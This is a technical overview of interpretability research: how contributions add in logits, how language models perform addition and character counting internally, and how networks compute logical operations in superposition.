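Suppose two components each add 3 to the correct answer's lead over its only rival. The table applies the test on three scales, from two starting points, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0:

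| | Neither | Either one | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting lead of −4** | | | | |
| Lead in logits | −4 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| Is it the top answer? | no | no | yes | 1 |
| **Starting lead of −2** | | | | |
| Lead in logits | −2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.98 | −0.36 |
| Is it the top answer? | no | yes | yes | −1 |

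The components always add in logits, and each one multiplies the odds by about 20. Their effects on probability interact, and whether they resemble an AND or an OR depends on the starting point. If we look only at the top answer, the same two components form a perfect AND in one case and a perfect OR in the other.

Heimersheim and Nanda give a similar example, in which adding 2 to a logit raises a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They recommend measuring the difference between two logits, where most effects add. Measuring accuracy can make an important component look irrelevant if its contribution alone doesn't change the top answer, and can attribute the whole effect to the one component whose contribution does.

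The choice of scale can change an experiment's conclusions. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested which token positions matter when GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. The relative importance of the subject's last token was 4.33 when measured in probabilities and 1.22 when measured in logit differences. When the prompts were corrupted differently, the figures were 1.74 and 0.77.

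KL divergence has a similar problem, because for small changes it grows roughly with the square of the change in logits. If two tokens are equally likely, shifting their logit difference by 0.5 gives a KL divergence of 0.031, and shifting it by 1 gives 0.120. Two components that each shift it by 0.5 would therefore seem to have almost twice as much effect together as the sum of their separate effects, even though their logit shifts simply add.

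Some interactions remain when we measure in logits. For example, Gong and colleagues measured Mary's lead in logits when they studied the backup heads in GPT-2 small, and the separate effects still did not add up. Softmax can't explain this, because the backup heads' own outputs changed when the main heads were missing.

### Tests of additivity in larger models

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, applied the same four-way calculation to each attention head and everything that bypasses it. They proved that corrupting a head and restoring it give the same measured effect only if this interaction is zero. They then measured the correlation between the two methods' rankings of the heads in models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, where 1 means identical rankings.

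| Task and type of corruption | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement, singular changed to plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Mary and John, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.92 |
| Mary and John, more different prompts | GPT-2 small | 0.51 |
| Mary and John, more different prompts | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The heads look almost additive when the two prompts are nearly the same, much as a curve looks straight over a short distance. When the prompts differ more, the interactions between them become large enough to change which heads seem important. A finding that the heads are additive therefore holds only for prompt differences about as large as those the researchers tested.

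The absence of an interaction doesn't rule out a discrete program either. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested 129 transformers that the compiler Tracr had produced from handwritten programs. In 99 of them, every interaction was practically zero. Tracr stores each variable separately, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. The test detects an interaction only when a later operation combines the patched component with something else the corruption changed, so it can miss logic inside a single component.

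Other recent tests give mixed results, partly because they use different scales. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, found that interactions between heads in the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct become stronger in deeper layers. But they measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where contributions that add in logits can appear to interact. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studies sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and measures the effect of removing heads by KL divergence. Removing ten heads together had 0.96 times the expected effect for one form of sycophancy and 1.27 to 1.48 times for two others. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of small changes in logits, which could account for the ratios above 1.

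*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) compares the effects of removing attention heads and MLP units separately and together in several medical language models. In AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was 24 per cent smaller than the sum of the separate effects, and in the other models the interactions were small. The paper interprets the shortfall as redundancy between the heads and the MLP units. An AND would also produce a shortfall, because once one input is missing, losing the other does no further harm. If one component backed up the other, the joint effect would be larger than the sum, as it was in GPT-2 small. A single measurement like this can't show whether redundancy or an AND caused the shortfall.

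To list several correct answers to a question, a model must recall them without repeating any. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) found that models raise the logits of all the correct answers and lower those of the answers already given. This is a soft version of "correct AND NOT already said". Most attention heads did some of both, so recall and suppression may not be independent in the way that Chughtai and colleagues' first condition requires.

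A model's answer need not be a sum of contributions from the words in the prompt, even if the model adds up its components' outputs at the end. *SPEX* (2025) gives the example of "never fails" in a positive review. Either word alone usually suggests criticism, but together they are praise. This resembles XNOR, which no single weighted sum with one cut-off can compute, so the model has to combine the words before the final addition.

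Butler and colleagues tested how well additive formulas describe such outputs by hiding random sets of words and recording how the output changed. A formula that gave each word a fixed amount soon stopped improving with more data. Formulas that included combinations of words were about 15 to 25 per cent more accurate. In one task, classifying film reviews, they measured a logit, so softmax did not cause the additive formula's failure there. About 200 terms matched the accuracy of the full formula, even though the reviews contained 256 to 512 words and the number of possible combinations was enormous.

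## How do large language models add and count?

Large language models add small numbers by combining many partial clues about the answer, such as its rough size and its last digit. Few of these clues identify the answer alone, but together they usually favour one number. This describes a model that answers in a single pass through its layers, without writing out any working. It doesn't show how good current models are at mathematics, because they tackle hard problems by writing long chains of working, with a new pass for every token, and the models in these studies are older and mostly much smaller.

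### Units that respond to ranges and remainders

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300 and answers that fit into one token. They used activation patching to look for a circuit, a subset of the model's parts that is enough to produce the behaviour.

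In Llama3-8B, the first MLP layer adds information about each number. One of its units responds to numbers above 100, and another to numbers ending in 8. A few attention heads then copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position. From layer 16 on, the MLP layers raise the logit of the right answer. When the researchers replaced all activations outside this circuit with their averages, the model kept 96 per cent of its performance, measured by how close the right answer's logit came to the highest one.

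In each of the later layers, only about 200 units (1.5 per cent) matter much for any one operation. The researchers plotted the activation of each of these units for every pair of numbers. One unit in layer 24 is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other units respond when the result leaves a certain remainder, when its digits fit a pattern, or when the two numbers are equal. Units that depend on only one of the two numbers often pass information to later layers instead of directly raising the answer's logit.

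Nikankin and colleagues call this method a "bag of heuristics". They assigned 91 per cent of the important units to at least one type. Switching off all the units of one type lowered accuracy on problems matching that type by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95 per cent, and lowered it less on other problems. Many answers stayed correct because units of other types still raised the right logit.

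The same addition of evidence explains some of the errors. In a sample of 100 problems, the ones Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching units, on average, than the ones it got right, but the units' total contribution to the right answer was slightly smaller. The model had the relevant heuristics, but their combined effect was too weak to produce the right answer.

### Numbers on a helix

A helix is a curve that winds around a straight line, like a coiled spring. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) finds that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent numbers on a more complicated version of this shape, with one line and four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. All numbers with the same last digit share a point on the circle of 10, and the circle of 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. The shape has nine coordinates, two for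 each circle and one for the line.

To test whether the models use this shape, the researchers changed the first number in a sum, then replaced its vector with the helix's approximation of the original number's vector. In GPT-J, this raised the right answer's logit by 7.21 at the best layer, compared with 8.34 for the original number's real vector and 3.09 for a polynomial curve with nine terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no useful effect, so having nine adjustable terms doesn't by itself explain the result.

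Small networks that learn modular addition also place numbers on circles, and Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that language models use the same "clock" procedure of adding angles. On the circle of 10, the number 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324 degrees. Their total is 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of 5. On the circle of 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, and their total of 342 degrees is the position of 95. GPT-J does this in three steps:

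1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position.
2. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for the sum.
3. MLP layers 19 to 27 read this helix and raise the logits of matching answers.

Suppose the last step scores each answer by the cosine of its angle from 95 on each circle, and gives the circles equal weight:

| Answer | Circle of 2 | Circle of 5 | Circle of 10 | Circle of 100 | Total |
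|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.998 | 1.12 |
| 93 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 195 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The circles clearly separate 95 from 94, but less clearly from 85, and only the line can separate it from 195. GPT-J's errors fit this pattern. It got 80.5 per cent of 10,000 sums right, and of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7 per cent were 10 too low and 27.9 per cent were 10 too high. A forgotten carry would also make an answer 10 too low, but these errors were no more common in sums that needed a carry.

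A model that used only the line would add poorly. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number vectors almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.997 (1 would be exact). But adding positions along this line gave the right answer less than 20 per cent of the time for sums below 100, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80 per cent of the time. The numbers 94 and 95 are so close on the line that a tiny error confuses them, but they are half a turn apart on the circle of 2. The researchers suggest that models use circles to protect against such errors.

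The researchers could not isolate how GPT-J's MLP layers combine the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum. The layers might multiply sines and cosines or do something closer to the "pizza" procedure. The helix for the sum also explained less of what happens inside Llama3.1-8B, which may use additional methods, than inside GPT-J.

### Working out 36 + 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, answers 36 + 59. They trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers that is made of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in activation space. Few features are active at once, so the researchers could follow how they raise and lower one another's activations.

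The trace shows two main paths. On the approximate path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. On the exact path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "6 plus 9" feature, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The exact path resembles looking up a sum in a memorised addition table.

Some made-up scores show how the two paths can produce an exact answer. Suppose the approximate path adds 10 to the logit of 92, and one less for each step away from 92 until it reaches zero. The exact path adds 10 to every number ending in 5:

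| Answer | Approximate path | Last-digit path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 94 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 95 | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| 85 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 105 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The approximate path alone would give 92, and the last-digit path alone could not distinguish between 5, 15, 25 and so on. With both, softmax gives 95 a probability of about 0.96 among the numbers from 0 to 198. As in factual recall, adding logits works as a soft AND. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be within 5 of the true sum. If the estimate were centred on 89, the answer would be 85, which is off by ten.

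When Claude adds 36 and 59, the approximate path estimates the size of the whole sum, including the carry from 6 + 9 = 15, so no separate step carries the 1. But when asked how it got 95, Claude described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. A model learns to explain addition from explanations in its training data, and it learns to add separately.

The researchers tested the paths by reversing features in the real model. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the approximate path stayed mostly intact, but the model answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. With the made-up scores, 88 would have scored highest because it is closer to 92, so the model's size signals must favour the nineties more strongly than the example does. The real model also has a path of intermediate precision. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91 rather than the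 92 expected from 6 + 6, so these interventions do not simply swap one digit for another.

The "6 plus 9" feature also provides an intermediate step that the model needs between copying the numbers and detecting a property of their sum. A detector for sums of 5, for example, should be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 but not for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A single unit, which applies one cut-off to a weighted sum, cannot compute this XOR pattern.

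### One method or several?

These accounts broadly agree that attention mainly brings the numbers together, that the MLP layers do most of the arithmetic, and that signals about size and remainders add up in the logits. None of the studies found a model adding column by column and carrying. The findings on GPT-J also agree on timing. Nikankin and colleagues could read the answer from the activations starting at about layer 17, near the end of the stage in which Kantamneni and Tegmark say the model builds the helix for the sum.

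They differ over whether the model represents the sum as a whole before choosing an answer. If it builds a helix for the sum, many of the later heuristic units use different parts of that shared result; otherwise, the heuristics are more independent. There is good evidence for the helix in GPT-J. At some layers, inserting the nine-part helix for the sum restored the answer better than inserting a general 27-dimensional summary of the activations.

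The helix describes two-digit addition in GPT-J well, but it only partly describes addition in language models generally. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, almost none of the features represented the complete answer until the last few layers. Some important features responded to numbers that begin with 9 or 95, a pattern the four circles do not describe well. The choice of problems may also matter. GPT-J answered only 23 per cent of additions correctly in the wider range that Nikankin and colleagues used, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that it represents three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones.

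### Counting characters in a line

Many documents limit the width of their lines, so a model that predicts such text must predict where each line ends. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model receives tokens, not letters, so it has to learn how long each token is and keep a running count of the characters in the line. From that count, it must work out how many characters are left and whether the next word fits. In one test passage with a limit of 50 characters, the current line had 42 and the next word was "aluminum". The word needs 9 characters, including the space before it, and only 8 are left.

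The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model usually predicted the line breaks correctly. They found ten features that track the number of characters so far. Each becomes active gradually, peaks and fades, and neighbouring features overlap. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges get wider as the count increases.

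The average activations for the 150 possible counts form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of its variation. A straight line would use fewer dimensions but make nearby counts hard to tell apart, while a separate dimension for each count would be wasteful. Replacing the six-dimensional part of the activations with its average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

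The line's width has a similar curve. To compare the two, some attention heads rotate one curve to line up with the other at a particular distance. For simplicity, suppose both curves are circles with 2 degrees per character, and a head's weights rotate the current count forward by 20 degrees, or 10 characters. With 10 characters left on the line, the rotated count matches the width exactly, and the cosine of the angle between them is 1. With 8 left, they are 4 degrees apart and the cosine is 0.998. With 40 left, it is 0.5.

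This head cannot distinguish 8 characters left from 12, since both are 4 degrees from its best match. A second head with a rotation of 40 degrees distinguishes them because it gives 0.914 for 8 and 0.961 for 12. Claude combines several heads with different offsets to estimate the remaining space.

The last step is simpler because the model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular directions. A single weighted sum with a cut-off can therefore separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. The comparison is close to an IF rule, but its inputs are estimates. A classifier that Gurnee and colleagues trained to read the character count from the activations was typically off by about 5 characters.

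Some character sequences interfere with the counting heads and disrupt the model's tracking of position. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up study, found that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks.

### Is a range detector a rule or a smooth bump?

The test that Nikankin and colleagues used cannot show that a unit labelled "active for results from 150 to 180" works like an IF rule. For each proposed range, they took the problems in that range and an equal number of problems on which the unit was most active. The unit got the label if the two sets overlapped by at least 60 per cent. A unit whose response peaks at 165 and falls off smoothly and evenly on both sides would score 100 per cent, since its strongest responses are exactly those from 150 to 180. The proposed ranges also came from a fixed list, so a unit active from 105 to 205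 would get the label "100 to 200".

A wave with a cut-off can produce such a unit. If s is the sum of the two numbers, consider

max(0, cos(3.6° × (s − 165)) − 0.588)

A unit can respond to a sum s with a wave that is cut off to 0 below a threshold. For example, its output could be 0.41 when s is 165, 0.22 when s is 155 or 175, and 0 when s is 150 or 180. Like a rule, it applies only within a fixed range, but its response rises and falls gradually inside that range. It also responds to sums around 65, because the wave repeats every 100, so other signals have to rule those out. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the total weighted input to each of GPT-J's most important units with a line and waves of this kind. When they put the fitted values into the model, it kept about 75 per cent of the performance it had with the real ones. Many heuristic units may therefore be waves with a cut-off.

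The character-count features are better described as smooth bumps than as on-off ranges. Ten ranges have 20 ends, so ten on-off features could divide the counts into at most 21 stretches. The graded activations of the ten features closely reproduce the curve through all 150 counts. Gurnee and colleagues consider the features and the curve two descriptions of the same thing, but found that the curve made it easier to understand how the model compares the count with the line's width.

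The last-digit features are closer to rules. A number can end in 6 or 7 but not in anything between, so a sharply peaked wave can give the same result as an exact test on every possible input. This is why the "6 plus 9" feature works like a table entry, even though soft arithmetic computes it.

### Symbols, words and code

If these units represent arithmetic rather than a style of prompt, they should also work when the same problem is written in another form. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. Accuracy varied widely with the form. On multiplication, Llama-3-8B got 75.4 per cent right in symbols, 96.9 per cent in code and 65.3 per cent in words.

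The researchers ranked the units in the later MLP layers by their effect on the answer for each form, then selected those that ranked highly in all three forms. When they kept enough of these shared units and removed all the others in those layers, the model retained nearly all of its performance on addition and subtraction. Removing the shared units quickly destroyed that performance, while removing the same number of random units had little effect.

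They then took problems that the model solved in one form but not in another, and copied the shared units' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 top-ranked units per layer corrected more than 97 per cent of failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication, while copying random units corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that most of the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. The experiment shows that the different forms share the units that produce the answer, but it cannot show where the failure began. The copied activations come from a run that had already computed the answer, so they could correct the output even if the model had processed the word problem incorrectly many layers earlier.

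The units' roles varied more across the three forms than their importance did. For addition, 53.9 per cent of the shared units that fitted any heuristic type fitted exactly the same types in all three forms, compared with 5.2 per cent expected by chance. The average over the four operations was lower, at 30.6 per cent. Some of the changes may come from units close to the 60 per cent threshold.

In a more natural example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's "6 plus 9" feature was also active in a list of academic references, just before the model predicted the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 was published in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998.

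### Quantities that are present but not used

A quantity can be easy to read from a network's activations even if the network does not use it. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to convert numbers to other bases. Each prompt gave a number N, a base B and a digit position D, counted from 0 on the right, and the model had to give the digit at that position. In base 16, for example, 255 is 15 × 16 + 15, so the digits at positions 0 and 1 are both 15. The models were right 99.83 per cent of the time on new combinations of N and B.

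The usual method is to divide N by B raised to the power D, round down, and take the remainder after dividing by B. At the token for D, linear probes (weighted sums fitted to predict a quantity from activations) recovered the power almost perfectly and the quotient with an R² of 0.96. But some of these quantities were already easy to recover from the random networks before training, so the probe results don't establish that the models followed the usual steps.

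To find out what the models used, Darade and Thorat replaced the information that the answer positions read from the D token with information from another prompt. If the answer positions were reading the quotient there, a prompt with a different N or B should have changed the answer, but it never did. When only D differed, the output switched to the other prompt's answer 99.84 per cent of the time. The models were reading only the digit position from that token, although it also contained the quotient. They combined N, B and D later, at the answer positions, where they might still carry out some version of the division.

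This result is a reason to doubt any account that depends only on probes. The studies of language models provide stronger evidence because they also changed the quantities they had found and observed the effect on the output. They overwrote numbers on the helix, reversed last-digit features and replaced character counts.

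## Can many logical operations share the same few units?

A neural network could be a logic circuit even if none of its units looks like a gate. Networks often store more features than they have units by representing the features as overlapping directions in the space of activations. This is called superposition, and it spreads each feature across many units that also represent other features. If a network also computes its ANDs and ORs in this overlapping form, the logic would be in the weights, but someone examining one unit at a time wouldn't see it.

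Sharing would also greatly reduce the number of units needed. A network with one ReLU gate for each AND would need 499,500 units to cover every pair of 1,000 features.

### Twelve ANDs on nine units

Nine units can compute 12 ANDs, as long as only two inputs are on at a time. Number the units 1 to 9 and place them in a three-by-three grid. The rows, columns and diagonals, including diagonals that wrap around the edges, form 12 sets of three units, and no two sets share more than one unit. Each AND gets one set as its code. Both of its inputs feed all three units in the code with a weight of 1, and every unit has a bias of −1, as in the single ReLU gate. The reading for an AND is the average of the three units in its code:

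| Inputs that are on | A AND B (units 1, 2, 3) | C AND D (units 1, 4, 7) | E AND F (units 1, 5, 9) | G AND H (units 4, 5, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| A, C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| A, C, E | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

When A and B are on, units 1, 2 and 3 each output 1, so "A AND B" correctly reads 1. "C AND D" reads 1/3 because it shares unit 1. A cut-off at 1/2 removes this interference and makes the first two rows correct.

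The method fails in the third row, where three inputs from different ANDs all feed into unit 1. The unit outputs 2, so every AND that uses it wrongly passes the cut-off. Longer codes allow more active inputs, but there is always a limit. The method therefore needs sparse features, meaning that only a few are on at once.

Applying the cut-off to each reading separately would take 12 more units and cancel the saving. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, avoid this by using one set of weights to average the units in each code and immediately spread the results over new overlapping codes. The cut-off then acts on the few units that those new codes share. With m ANDs and n units, the interference at each unit is at most proportional to m(log m)²/n², so doubling the number of units cuts this limit to a quarter. Keeping the interference small enough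 for the cut-off to remove takes a number of units proportional to √m·log m.

### Every pair at once

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) presents a layer that computes the AND of every pair of features. Each unit has a bias of −1 and receives a random subset of the features, each with a weight of 1. Its output is therefore the number of active features in its subset minus one, or zero if none is active. The reading for a pair is the average output of the units whose subsets contain both features.

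Suppose each feature feeds a random tenth of the units. The average readings are then:

| Features on | Pair with both on | Pair with one on | Pair with neither on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

A cut-off of 1/2 works when three features are active, but when 20 are active, every pair counts as true. A cut-off high enough for 20 would miss the true pairs when only three are active.

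Hänni and colleagues proved how many units are enough when the number of active features is fixed and small. The figures leave out extra factors of log m:

| Task with m features | Units |
|---|---|
| All pairwise ANDs, with a separate input for each feature | a power of log m |
| All pairwise ANDs, with inputs already in superposition | √m |
| A deep logic circuit, m features wide | m^(2/3) |

The deep circuit alternates layers of gates with layers that correct errors, because the interference could otherwise grow exponentially with depth.

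These savings appear only when m is large. In the first case, the proof uses about (log m)⁸ units. Even ignoring constant factors, that is more than one unit per pair until m reaches about 10,000.

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a suitable weighted sum can read any pairwise AND from a wide enough layer with random weights. A network may therefore not use an AND that researchers can read from its activations. Hänni and colleagues suggest that the same effect could explain why researchers have been able to read arbitrary XORs of concepts from language models.

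### The limits of packing

Adler and Shavit proved that their construction is close to the best possible. Any network of their type needs at least on the order of √(m·log m) units to compute m chosen ANDs. Ignoring constant factors, a million ANDs need at least 3,700 units, and 13,800 are enough.

The lower limit comes from counting the possible tasks. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, so specifying one pair takes about 19 bits, and specifying a list of 1,000 ANDs takes about 19,000. The weights must contain this information, whatever the network's design. At 8 bits per weight, this requires about 2,400 weights, or one square layer with 49 units on each side.

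In general, n units can compute at most about n²/log n ANDs. The number of features that n units can store may grow exponentially with n, so a network can hold far more features than it can combine. Hänni and colleagues' first result appears to exceed this limit because they count only the units in the middle, not the weights that feed those units and read out each pair.

The bounds assume that two inputs are active. Adler and Shavit's method extends to v active inputs, but it then needs about v·2ᵛ·log m times as many units. The v·2ᵛ part of that factor rises from 8 for two active inputs to 10,240 for ten.

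The vector that stores the features also has to be long enough. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives each feature a random direction and each AND its own output unit, so its result is about the vector's length, not the number of units. For a million features with ten on at a time, its formulas give a minimum of between 1,400 and 2,600 dimensions for reading all 500 billion pairs, depending on the cut-off and on what counts as success. A cut-off above 1.5, the midpoint between one active input and two, works better than the midpoint itself because pairs with one feature on vastly outnumber pairs with both on. Getting every AND right with high probability takes fewer dimensions than bringing the average number of errors close to zero, because errors come in bursts when one feature, by chance, causes errors in many ANDs at once.

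Language models may need many ANDs to memorise facts, since "Michael" and "Jordan" suggest basketball only in combination. Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) describes hand-built MLP layers that store F facts with about F·log F weights, which matches the growth rate of Adler and Shavit's lower bound. The hand-built layers' capacity is within a factor of 6 to 10 of that of trained layers. Packed ANDs are therefore a plausible account of factual memory, but trained layers could reach a similar capacity by another method.

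### Reading a formula from trained weights

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, looked for overlapping codes in networks that had learned Boolean formulas from examples. Their main example is a network with 16 true-or-false inputs, 16 ReLU units and one output. Its formula joins eight ANDs with OR, starting with "(x₃ AND x₁₁) OR (x₉ AND x₁₃)", and uses each input once. Training used 30,000 examples, each with two to six inputs on.

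The trained weights look random until paired inputs are placed side by side, keeping only the units that push the output towards true. The two inputs in each pair then have almost identical weights. For example, the paired inputs 3 and 11 both have positive weights into units 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. These units have negative biases, as an AND requires. Inputs 3 and 4 belong to different ANDs and share only units 0 and 4, so together they produce a much weaker signal.

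Other units push the output towards false. Their paired inputs tend to have weights of opposite sign, which cancel when both inputs are on. Such a unit responds when only one input of the pair is on, much like an XOR.

To recover the formula, Adler and colleagues ignored the signs of the weights and compared their sizes. They matched each input with the one whose weights correlated most closely with its own. They tested this on ten random formulas for each of several network sizes and amounts of training data. When a network had enough data to learn its formula well, the method recovered nearly all the pairs. However, it assumes the formula consists of two-input ANDs. It identifies the pairs of inputs, but not the operation that combines them.

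In another test, the signs of the weights were enough to define the codes. A network with 128 inputs and 128 units learned to say whether an input contained four 1s in a row. The researchers defined the code for each position as the units that push towards true and have four positive weights in a row starting there. Each code had about 13 units. They then used the codes and the units' activations to locate the runs of 1s, although training had only required a yes or no. Over 50 training runs, this method found exactly the right positions for 82.6 per cent of inputs. As a yes-or-no test, the codes gave false alarms on 6.8 per cent of negative inputs and missed 7.7 per cent of positive ones, compared with 0.7 and 1.7 per cent for the network itself. The codes therefore explain much of the network's behaviour, but not all of its accuracy.

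A network may also learn a different formula from the one its trainers had in mind. When Adler and colleagues trained a network on an AND of ORs, it learned the equivalent "NOT (an OR of ANDs)" with every input negated.

Adler and colleagues trained networks with 16, 32 and 64 units on formulas made of four-input ANDs. The results are good evidence that training can produce overlapping logic, but not that it can fit more gates than there are units. Errors began to rise when the number of ANDs reached about the number of units, and the researchers acknowledge that the networks didn't really achieve superposition.

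The number of weights explains why. With 32 inputs and 32 units there are 1,024 weights. About half belong to units that push towards true, and about half of those are positive, which leaves 256. If the formula has 32 ANDs with four inputs each, that is enough to give each AND about two units. The trained networks reached this limit, and errors appeared when the average fell below about two units per AND. But the codes overlapped even with eight ANDs and 16 units, where each AND could have had its own units. Adler and colleagues suggest that training finds overlapping solutions because there are many more of them than separate ones.

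All of these networks have one hidden layer. If a known set of weights mixes the inputs first, multiplying by those weights reveals the codes again. Adler and colleagues propose repeating this layer by layer in deeper networks, but they don't yet have a reliable way to do it.

### What training finds when units are scarce

*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) trained networks directly on Hänni and colleagues' task of computing every pairwise AND. The standard version had 100 inputs, with three on at a time, and 1,000 ReLU units to compute 4,950 pairs. The networks learned the task, but every unit had a substantial weight from every input and contributed to every output, instead of being connected to only a small random subset.

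The weights into each unit had roughly two values, such as 0.1 and −0.25. For any two inputs, the units therefore fall into four groups. With a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs on, their outputs are:

| First input, second input | Both weights 0.1 | 0.1 and −0.25 | −0.25 and 0.1 | Both weights −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
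| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last groups, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, the outputs of AND. Other inputs add noise, but it mostly averages out because each group contains many units.

A different weighted sum of the same four groups gives XOR, so none of these units is specifically an AND gate. The units respond in different ways, and the next set of weights determines the logical operation. Newgas found a similar pattern of output weights when the first layer kept its random starting weights. The two-valued weights reduced the error only by a constant factor.

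In Newgas's approximate analysis, this dense arrangement is more accurate than Hänni and colleagues' sparse one when few inputs are on, because it averages over more units. It also needs sparse inputs. With ten or more inputs on, networks often learned a sum instead of AND, especially when they had no more units than inputs. Their output was about 0.4 times the number of active inputs in the pair.

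Another toy model had seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 ReLU units. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced its success to a connection that bypassed the units and unintentionally mixed the inputs, which changed the task the units had to learn. The model's advantage grew with the amount of mixing and disappeared without it.

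Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing and confirmed that a network trained in the ordinary way, to minimise squared error, learns 50 of the functions and ignores the other 50. They then minimised the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more. An error of 1 on half the functions and 0 on the rest averages 0.5 by either measure. An error of 0.7 on every function averages 0.49 when squared but only 0.24 when raised to the fourth power, so spreading the error across all the functions gives a much lower loss under the fourth power.

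With this change, the network computed all 100 functions about equally well. Each input had a code of five to seven units, and each unit belonged to 10 to 12 codes. When the researchers moved one input's activations onto the units in another input's code, the strongest output always switched to the second input's. A network rebuilt from only the codes and three numbers had 1.13 times the original network's error. Computing half the functions perfectly and ignoring the rest gave 28 times the original error.

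Training can therefore produce computation in superposition, but in this setup whether it does depends on the error measure. Language models are trained on the probability they give to the correct next token, which is neither of these measures, so we can't infer from this result whether they compute in superposition.

### Are real features on or off?

The constructions for packing ANDs assume that each feature is either on or off. Interference is harder to remove with graded features, because if 0.3 is a legitimate value, a cut-off at 1/2 removes information as well as noise.

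In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network, the set of active units is an on-off code that identifies the input, and the strength of their activations conveys its size. The output also rises gradually with the input, so the same units compute many graded functions rather than many logical ones.

Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, trained a small network on a task that calls for on-off values. The input was a mixture of several tokens in varying amounts, and the network had to give each of them equal probability. It learned an on-off code for each token, and its hidden layer flattened the varying amounts to nearly the same level. A token outside the mixture could also get a full share of the probability if the codes of the tokens in the mixture together covered all of its own. Such errors were rare but nearly all-or-nothing, as they are in a Bloom filter, a compact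 data structure for testing whether an item is in a set. Gibson notes that there is no evidence that language models use this method.

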